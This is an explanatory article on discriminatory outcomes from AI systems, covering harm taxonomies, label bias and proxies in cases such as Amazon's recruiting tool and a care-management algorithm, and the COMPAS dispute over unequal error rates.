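# Discriminatory outcomes from AI: unequal allocation, stereotyped output and neglected viewpoints

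## What counts as a discriminatory outcome

An outcome from artificial intelligence (AI) is discriminatory when a system that scores, ranks or describes people produces worse results for one group than for another. Employers, banks and public agencies use such systems to help choose whom to interview, lend to or investigate, and chatbots and image generators describe people to large audiences. Researchers mostly compare groups by traits such as race, sex, age or disability. The worse-off group may be a minority or a majority, and sometimes its members share only an opinion.

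Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a manager who trains a program on CVs and people's ratings of them to help hire laboratory technicians. The program rates women as suitable far less often than men. A qualified woman gets no interview and may never learn why. This is an allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a job, loan or treatment, from some groups more than others.

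A representational harm occurs when a system's output stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource. For example, if someone asks an image generator for twenty pictures of a judge and every picture shows a man, the pictures leave women out of a position of authority, even though nobody has lost a job.

A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less accurately for one group than for another. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognition made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. A chatbot also serves one group less well if a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal and it gives the majority's answer with no sign that another exists. This example stretches the definition a little,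 because a contested question has no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy.

### Where the categories come from

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in *The Problem With Bias*, a paper for a 2017 conference on the history of computing. That December, Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, presented the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Long Beach, California. WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* reported that nearly 8,000 people attended the conference.

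Part of Crawford's complaint concerned the word "bias", which in machine learning usually meant an estimation error or a lopsided sample. Researchers talked much less about what a system did to different groups of people. According to Gizmodo's report of the talk, Crawford defined allocative harm as what happens "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Representational harm happens when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", which Crawford said can occur whether or not anyone goes without a resource.

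The addition mattered because much of the technology shown at that conference does not allocate anything. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that programs that caption photographs or translate sentences are seldom used to decide who gets a loan. These programs shape what people believe about a group, and so affect the group's standing. Even so, there is still more research on allocation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

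Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied how computing researchers described harm. They collected 172 articles and frameworks, recorded every harm each one described, and grouped the harms under five headings.

| Kind of harm | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as facts of nature | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
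| Allocative | Loss of opportunity; economic loss | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people never see them |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation; extra effort; loss of the service or its benefit | Speakers change how they talk so that a voice assistant will understand them |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control; violence through technology; damage to health; loss of privacy | A man uses a car's app to track and harass a former partner |
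| Societal | Damage to public information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts interfere in an election |

Shelby and colleagues took the first three headings from earlier work, which already defined them fairly consistently. They created the interpersonal and societal headings themselves, from 66 and 68 separate descriptions of harm respectively, compared with 35 for the other three headings combined. Many of the harms under these two headings, such as disinformation and violence through technology, already had established names, but separate branches of computing studied them, often in isolation from other research on harm. The older headings have since entered guidance for practitioners, such as *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), which lists the same sub-types of allocative and quality-of-service harm.

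The one-sided chatbot is hard to classify in this scheme. Shelby and colleagues tie quality-of-service harm to identities such as ethnicity, gender and disability, and people who hold an unpopular opinion may not share any of these. When dominant views crowd out other ways of knowing, the taxonomy classifies the damage as a societal harm, under public information. Both descriptions can apply to the same chatbot, because it can give an individual user a poor answer and also affect public debate by giving millions of people that same answer.

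### Whether the kinds stay apart

These kinds of harm can overlap. In her keynote, Crawford cited a 2013 report by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up adverts for criminal background checks. Such adverts do representational harm by linking a group with crime, and they also do allocative harm if an employer looks up an applicant, sees one and picks someone else as a result. Face recognition that fails on Black women is a quality-of-service problem, but Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, also counts it as erasure and as demeaning. A speech recogniser that mistranscribes some accents becomes an allocative problem when employers use it on video applications.

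Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they read. This supports the objection less than it seems to, since a single article can discuss several unrelated harms. Crawford's own later view is stronger support, because she came to find the scheme too limited. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) wrote in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that a choice between allocational and representational harm does not capture how varied and context-dependent harms are.

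The best reason to keep the distinction is Kong's argument that the harms are wrong for different reasons. Screening out qualified women is wrong because it violates distributive equality, the principle that people should get fair shares. That principle explains little about what is wrong with the pictures of judges, because the pictures don't distribute anything, and giving women more interviews would not fix them. Kong explains that harm using relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people treat one another as equals and no group ranks above another.

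Kong also holds that accurate output can be discriminatory. Pictures that show chief executives as men can strengthen the expectation that men should lead, even where most chief executives are men. Many readers will not go that far and will say that an accurate picture wrongs nobody. The example of the judges is easier because the output is also inaccurate. In a country where a third of judges are women, six or seven of the twenty pictures should show women, but the generator shows none.

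In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish types of harm by their relation to social hierarchy. Representational harms entrench a hierarchy, while allocative and quality-of-service harms enact it by distributing money, opportunity or working technology according to it. The paper also separates what a system produces from how that output affects people, which earlier definitions tended to blur. For example, a researcher can count stereotyped sentences in a chatbot's output, but the count does not show whether the sentences changed anyone's beliefs.

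The distinction also matters in practice. A rejected applicant can complain, but a representational harm affects the standing of a whole group, as Katzman and colleagues stress, and may leave no particular person with a claim. They also sorted the tests that researchers run on image-tagging systems into five families and found that each family could measure any of four representational harms. A test result therefore means little unless researchers specify which harm they are testing for. Remedies can also conflict. If a tagging system stops labelling people by sex, it no longer treats sex as something visible in a face, but it also stops recognising women as women in images where that is relevant.

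### How the systems are built

Suresh and Guttag use a lender as their running example of how a predictive model is built from records. The lender gathers data on, say, 1,000 people. The inputs are each person's debts, income, occupation and number of credit cards, and the target is whether the person repaid an earlier loan. A target is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from what the model's user cares about. The lender's team trains the model on 600 records, uses 100 to choose between versions, and tests the chosen version on the remaining 300.

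The model combines the inputs into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the person will repay. During training, a program compares this score with what happened and calculates a penalty, commonly −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a borrower who repaid, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave repayment a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if it gave 0.2. The program then adjusts the weight on each input to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this process many times.

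A lender that uses a model to score applicants must also choose a cut-off for approval. With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender approves an applicant who scores 0.64 and refuses one who scores 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.55, it approves both. Changing the cut-off changes who is harmed by the model's errors, even though the model stays the same.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model receives a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word, or strictly to every fragment of a word. The penalty can be −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. Suppose that after some phrase about a judge the text continues with "his" in 80 passages out of 100 and with "her" in 20. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives those words probabilities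 of 0.8 and 0.2. Training therefore rewards the model for reproducing the text's association between judges and men, without anyone having to decide that it should. Image generators pick up similar associations from pictures and their captions.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They also add other kinds of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, but contested questions have no checkable answer, so the preferences of the people comparing answers strongly influence how the model responds to them.

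The uses of the two kinds of system now overlap. An employer can paste fifty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The chatbot is being used as a predictive model, though nobody has specified what it should predict or tested its rankings against how past employees performed.

### Four terms from law

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Deleting it from the records seldom removes it from the model, because permitted inputs such as a postcode or a name can carry information about it. These inputs are called proxies, and computer scientists call the problem redundant encoding. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that it is not obvious how strong a correlation with a protected attribute must be to cause concern, or how relevant an input must be to justify using it anyway. Income,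 for example, predicts repayment but also differs between the sexes, and a lender that dropped every input of that sort would have little information left for assessing applicants.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as a program would if it took points off for women's names. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification. For example, a program that rejects every CV with a gap of more than a year will turn away more women wherever women take more career breaks, so the employer would need a good reason for the rule. The legal tests for both are more detailed and differ between countries.

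### Difference, cause and wrong

Arguments about biased systems often stall because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is whether outcomes differ between groups, which is a matter of counting. If a program shortlists 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women, the rates are 30% and 20%. With numbers this small, a program that favoured neither sex would show a gap at least that wide about one time in fifteen. Whoever does the counting must also choose whether to count the program's shortlist, the list after a recruiter has changed it, or the people who end up with jobs. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best "a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

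Investigators use two different comparisons to test whether the system caused the difference. In a correspondence audit, they submit applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name, and compare the decisions. The other method compares the program's choices with those the employer's recruiters would have made from the same applicants without it. The two methods can give different results. A program that ignores names may pass an audit that varies only names yet still widen the gap through proxies, and a program that marks women down may do so less than the recruiters it replaced.

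Neither comparison settles whether the difference is wrong. Kong recounts a dispute over Uber, the ride-hailing company, where female drivers earn less than male drivers. Economists traced the gap to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers discriminated. Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan replied in their 2023 book *Fairness and Machine Learning* that these factors have their own causes. Women may leave the platform after customers harass them, and so gain less experience; they face more disapproval for driving fast; and they avoid some well-paid areas because they feel unsafe there. As Kong recounts it, the reply does not quantify these effects, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain. The two sides disagree about whether a company does wrong when its system turns burdens that society already places on women into lower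 pay, though they may agree about the gap and its immediate causes.

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) distinguishes harms from wrongs, following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to someone's interests, and a wrong is treatment that nobody could morally defend. If an automated system selects an employee for redundancy and the choice is justified, the employee is harmed but not wronged. In an example from Kong, an insurer's model overcharges owners of red cars because it wrongly treats colour as a sign of risk. Kong considers this mainly an economic failure, since no lasting social hierarchy places owners of red cars below everyone else.

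Treating groups differently may be unfair even when there is a real difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security. Some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, but airports scan every bag, and many people would think it unfair to search only the passengers a model rated as risky.

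## How past records and the choice of target produce unequal scores

The manager whose program rated few women suitable as laboratory technicians collects many more CVs from women and trains the program again, but it still rates women low. Suresh and Guttag compare him with a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Her model improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks, because its training data had included too few women. More data doesn't help the manager because his program was trained on bad labels. A label is the value of the target recorded for one past case, and his labels were people's ratings of earlier candidates. If the raters undervalued women, the labels on the extra CVs reflected the same undervaluation.

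Suppose raters give women half a point less than equally able men on a ten-point scale. A model trained on those ratings minimises its training error by taking off the half point too. Ordinary testing does not reveal this bias, because the same raters labelled the records that the developers held back for the test. A model that copies the raters therefore does well.

Label bias occurs when errors in the recorded target disadvantage one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives arrests and diagnoses as examples. Arrest records depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and medical records leave out illnesses that no doctor diagnosed.

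### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, published by Reuters, that the company began work in 2014 on programs that gave applicants one to five stars. Its engineers built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

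By 2015 Amazon had noticed that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

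The engineers made the programs neutral to the terms they had found. People familiar with the project told Dastin that this did not guarantee the programs wouldn't sort applicants in other discriminatory ways. Such sorting is hard to detect because few people would think of a verb like "executed" as a sign of an applicant's sex, and nobody can check 50,000 terms and all their combinations by hand. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

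The Amazon case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin's report relies on five anonymous sources and gives no figures for how far women's ratings fell. It also doesn't state what the models were trained to predict, so they may have copied past hiring decisions or merely favoured CVs that resembled the typical applicant's. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and by the end its results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations.

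### Cost in place of illness

The choice of target can produce unequal scores even when every record is accurate. Suppose two patients are equally ill. Over a year, the health system spends 10,000 on the first but only 7,000 on the second, who misses appointments because the clinic is far away and it is hard to take time off work. A model that predicts cost perfectly scores them 10,000 and 7,000, so a programme of extra nursing with a cut-off of 8,000 admits only the first. The scores differ because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness.

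In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this in a commercial program. American hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. Outside researchers can rarely examine such programs, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the target and records of the patients' later health.

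The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The program used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next. Its makers left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

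Black and white patients with the same score had similar health care spending. Care for Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, compared with $4,995 for white patients with that score. This property, called calibration, means that a given score corresponds to the same actual outcome, on average, in every group.

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. These measurements strengthen the finding because a count of diagnosed conditions may miss illnesses in people with poor access to doctors.

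Spending explains the difference. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, working hours, doctors' attitudes and patients' mistrust, but do not estimate how much each contributes. They cite one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

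The paper gives two widely different estimates of what a less biased selection would look like. The larger comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health during the year in question, which no hospital knows in advance, so these figures are more useful as a measure of the bias than as a prediction of what a new model could achieve.

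For the second estimate, the researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target, and none used race as an input.

| Target used in training | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
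| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, which is a drawback if the hospital runs the programme to save money. Doctors also influenced who was enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 29.2% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions.

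When the target is wrong, giving the model more information can do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses this case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a program selects. Suppose patients like the two equally ill ones are equally common and the model receives only their diagnoses. It cannot tell them apart, so it predicts the average cost of 8,500 for both, and both get into the program. If it also receives a postcode that reveals who lives far from a clinic, it can predict 10,000 for the first patient and 7,000 for the second. Its cost predictions are now more accurate, but the second patient loses a place in the program.

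### Health algorithms since 2019

Cost has remained a common target. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes outreach programmes in Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, as typically relying on models trained to predict high costs.

A related problem affects the algorithms that states use to identify "medically frail" adults on Medicaid. The label matters more since a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made coverage for many adults conditional on work or similar activity but exempted the frail. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* reports that existing algorithms miss most adults with functional disabilities, with worse gaps for Native American, Black and rural enrollees. An algorithm that looks for listed diagnoses tends to overlook disabled people who seldom see a doctor. The paper's redesigned algorithm counts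 more diagnoses, uses records shared between health providers and no longer requires a doctor's certificate. It found more disabled people in every group and narrowed the racial gaps, but differences between rural and urban enrollees of the same race remained.

Disease predictions can have the same fault. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, review seven disputed medical algorithms, including calculators that help doctors decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. An early calculator, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients. But doctors used it to judge heart risk in general, and it left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A widely used successor also left out heart failure, but the American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include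 it.

Coots and colleagues also describe a score that predicts whether a patient hospitalized with heart failure will die there. In the records used to build it, Black patients died less often than others. One possible explanation is that patients who already had a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted to the cardiology ward, and fewer Black patients had one. The Black patients who were admitted there may therefore have had unusually good care beforehand. If so, the score could underestimate the risk to Black patients at a hospital where they have had worse care, even though every death in the records was recorded correctly.

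### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Amazon's engineers tried to remove signs of sex, and the care-management program never used race. Both systems still produced unequal scores. A little algebra shows why, using the raters who take half a point off for women. Suppose a developer deletes sex from the records and trains the model to minimise its average squared error. For any set of inputs, the score then approaches the average label of the people who have those inputs:

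score = average true ability − 0.5 × share of women among people with these inputs

If a CV mentions a women's chess club and 98% of such CVs come from women, the model takes 0.49 off the score. If a CV contains no clue to the applicant's sex and half of the applicants are women, it takes off 0.25, whether a man or a woman wrote the CV. Deleting sex from the inputs therefore shifts some of the penalty onto men, especially men whose CVs resemble women's, and leaves the rest on women. Deletion achieves less when the remaining inputs reveal a person's sex more precisely.

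A national child-welfare system in Latin America had both faults, a poor target and proxies for an attribute that its developers had removed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe an audit of the system that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in 2019 and 2020. The system scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven official sources, such as the census and criminal records. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices, with alerts for the 5% of children at highest estimated risk. Officials presented the score as the likelihood that a child's rights would be violated.

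The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Eticas tested five possible targets and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best, although it was not the closest to a violation of rights. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without being separated, because programmes are full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore directed caseworkers towards children who resembled the agency's past cases. Even on its own target, it failed to flag about one in four of the children who were later separated.

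The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, yet indigenous children received higher scores than other children, at a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78. Scores also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. The higher scores are not necessarily errors, because indigenous children may have faced more danger. Officials may also have been quicker to take them from their families, and the records of separations don't show which explanation is right. Leaving out indigenous status also made the gap harder to monitor, since the model's data no longer showed who was indigenous. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

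Foreign children had the opposite problem. The model rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many foreign children had no national identity number and so were probably missing from some of the records. A low score can therefore reflect missing records rather than low risk.

Outsiders cannot check these findings, because the bodies that commissioned the audit never published it and Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country. Eticas had also publicly warned before the audit that the system would work as a detector of poverty. The point about the target depends least on trust in the auditors, because any reader can see that a family separation is different from a violation of a child's rights.

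### When leaving race out makes scores less accurate

The missing identity numbers are an example of an input measured less well for one group. Family history of a disease gives a simpler example. In a hypothetical group of 100 white and 100 Black patients, 20 patients of each race have a family history and a 10% risk of the disease, and the other 80 have a 2% risk. The records show the family history of all 20 white patients but only 10 of the 20 Black patients, and list the other 10 as having none. Patients listed as having no family history therefore have an average risk of 2% if they are white and 2.9% if they are Black, because 10 of the 90 Black patients with that entry do have a family history. A model that is not given race assigns everyone with the entry a risk of about 2.5%, which is too high for white patients and too low for Black patients.

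*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* found this pattern in real data, where Black participants' family history was under-reported. The model underestimated their risk when it did not use race. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under that version, and 74.4% when the model used race. Including race therefore placed more Black participants in the higher-risk half, whereas critics of race adjustment often fear that it will push Black patients into lower-risk categories and deprive them of care.

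Unequal scores do not always affect patients much. Coots and colleagues used a national health survey of about 18,000 people to build two simple models of diabetes risk, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian participants and overestimated it for white participants. But the two models made the same screening recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the rest were close to the cut-off, where being screened or not makes little difference. Including race raised the estimated overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%, a gain to weigh against the risk of encouraging doctors to treat race as a biological fact.

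A better measurement can sometimes remove the need to choose between using race and accepting less accurate estimates. Older equations for estimating kidney function included a term for race. When many hospitals dropped the term, the equations probably underestimated Black patients' kidney function. Researchers then replaced race with cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood, and got estimates that were roughly calibrated for all groups.

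### Better prediction with unequal gains

Scores can also become more unequal when a model gets better at predicting an outcome its user actually cares about. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models of default with machine learning, using data on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, using machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

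The newer models could produce this change by inferring a borrower's race from other inputs, known in the paper as triangulation, or by being flexible enough to find real patterns in default that the older models were too simple to capture. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change mainly to flexibility.

A more flexible model can produce unequal scores without any information about race. In an invented example, an older model puts everyone with a small deposit in one class and predicts that 6% will default. A flexible model finds that those with irregular incomes default at a rate of 9% and the others at 3%. The class has equal numbers of Black and white borrowers, but 60% of the Black borrowers have irregular incomes, compared with 40% of the white borrowers. The flexible model therefore raises the average predicted risk from 6% to 6.6% for Black borrowers and lowers it to 5.4% for white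 borrowers. Most white borrowers get a better score than before and most Black borrowers get a worse one, although Black borrowers with regular incomes gain as much as white borrowers with regular incomes.

The labels did not cause this gap, so correcting them would not close it. A lender could go back to the older model, but it would then charge reliable borrowers, Black and white, for the defaults of others. Whether lenders should do that is a question of fairness that making the model more accurate cannot settle.

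### Changing the target

When the choice of target causes unequal scores, replacing the target can work well. The maker of the care-management program repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients from across the country. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a new target, an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a trial on existing data, and the 2019 paper describes the improved product as a plan.

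*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests whether a method called AEquity can identify the least biased of the same three targets (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions). The test used 1,024 records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The paper reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could therefore compare targets before paying to build a full model.

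A target that seems closer to the real aim can introduce a new bias. Some lung-cancer screening models predict who will develop the disease, while another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from a scan, which seems a better measure of benefit. But Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, for reasons that include income and where they live, so Coots and colleagues warn that such a model may partly predict social disadvantage and rank Black patients lower because of it.

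A developer can only switch to a target that someone has recorded. Hospitals had diagnoses and blood tests to use in place of cost. But a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it did not hire. In some cases researchers can collect the missing outcome. The survey behind the diabetes models gave participants a blood test, which could detect the disease in people whom no doctor had diagnosed. If the researchers had relied on participants' own reports of a diagnosis, they could have underestimated the risk in groups with poor access to care.

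There is no simple test for whether a child's rights have been violated. If an agency records six cases per 1,000 children in a district, the true rate may be six, or it may be 30 if the agency found only one case in five. Officials cannot tell which is true by collecting more records from the same agency. They would have to visit a random sample of homes that the agency has never had reason to enter, and most of those families would have done nothing wrong.

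## How a cut-off turns scores into unequal errors

Even a model with the right target and good records can lead to more wrong decisions in one group than in another. The difference arises when a court, lender or hospital uses a cut-off to turn each score into a yes or a no. Judges in Broward County, Florida, consulted a program when deciding which defendants to release before trial, and much of the argument about these unequal errors goes back to that program.

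### The COMPAS dispute

The program, COMPAS, was developed by the company Northpointe and scored each defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. It used more than 100 factors, such as age, sex and criminal history, but not race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants and set out their evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

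The journalists obtained two years of scores through a public records request and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe labelled those scores medium or high risk. Their counts cover 6,150 Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
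| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Nearly every measure in the dispute comes from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | People with a new arrest ÷ everyone | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | Flagged people ÷ everyone | 59% | 35% |
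| True positive rate (TPR) | Flagged people with a new arrest ÷ all people with a new arrest | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Flagged people with no new arrest ÷ all people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged people with a new arrest ÷ all flagged people | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's main charge was that COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest whom it had flagged, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had failed to flag 48% of white defendants, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

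Northpointe replied that fairness should be judged by predictive value rather than by these measures. Predictive value was similar for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Rates of new arrest were also similar at each score, so COMPAS was close to calibrated by race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 had a new arrest.

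ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest COMPAS had flagged, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people had a new arrest. A judge reading a score needs to know how often flagged people are rearrested, but a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being flagged.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated how unequal false positive rates would affect sentences. If a court added 12 months to every flagged defendant's sentence, then among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve on average over two and a half months more than white defendants. In this group, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier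 offences and the seriousness of the charge.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova also showed that Northpointe could not have removed the gap in error rates while keeping predictive values equal. Take N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. The program correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

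FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 800 people, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and both groups have a PPV of 80% and a TPR of 70%. In the first group, 400 people have the outcome and the program flags 280 of them. Those 280 are 80% of all flags, so the program also wrongly flags 70 of the 400 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 17.5%. In the second group, 160 people have the outcome and the program flags 112 of them. It also wrongly flags 28 of the 640 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 4.4%.

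The formula leaves open which measure to let vary. Chouldechova calculated that if the program's PPV and false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County matched those for white defendants, it would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ, which a court can do by setting a different cut-off for each group.

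Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
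- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If a is the average score of people with the outcome and b is the average score of people without it, then p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to b = p(1 − a + b). If a and b are the same in two groups with different values of p, this equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − a + b = 0. Then b = 0 and a = 1, so everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

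COMPAS met neither exception, since the base rates were 51% and 39% and it classified only about 65% of defendants correctly. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement, so replacing the program with a panel of experts would not avoid the problem. Equal base rates do not guarantee equal errors at a cut-off either. If two groups have the same average risk but the risks in one are more spread out, more of that group's members may fall above the cut-off, including more who would never have had the outcome.

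### The case for one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think equal error rates are a poor goal, so they do not regard the theorem as a serious limit on fairness. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cut-off to everyone, chosen by weighing the decision's benefits and harms. For example, if preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is at least 50%.

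Under such a rule, false positive rates can differ between groups even though everyone faces the same standard. In an invented example, every defendant's true risk of reoffending is either 60% or 20%. Group A has 100 people at each level, and group B has 50 at 60% and 150 at 20%. A court with a cut-off of 50% detains everyone at the higher level. Among people who would not have reoffended, it detains 40 of 120 in group A (33%) and 20 of 140 in group B (14%). The court could lower group A's rate to 14% by releasing 57 of its 100 higher-risk people, but it would still detain everyone in group B with the same risk.

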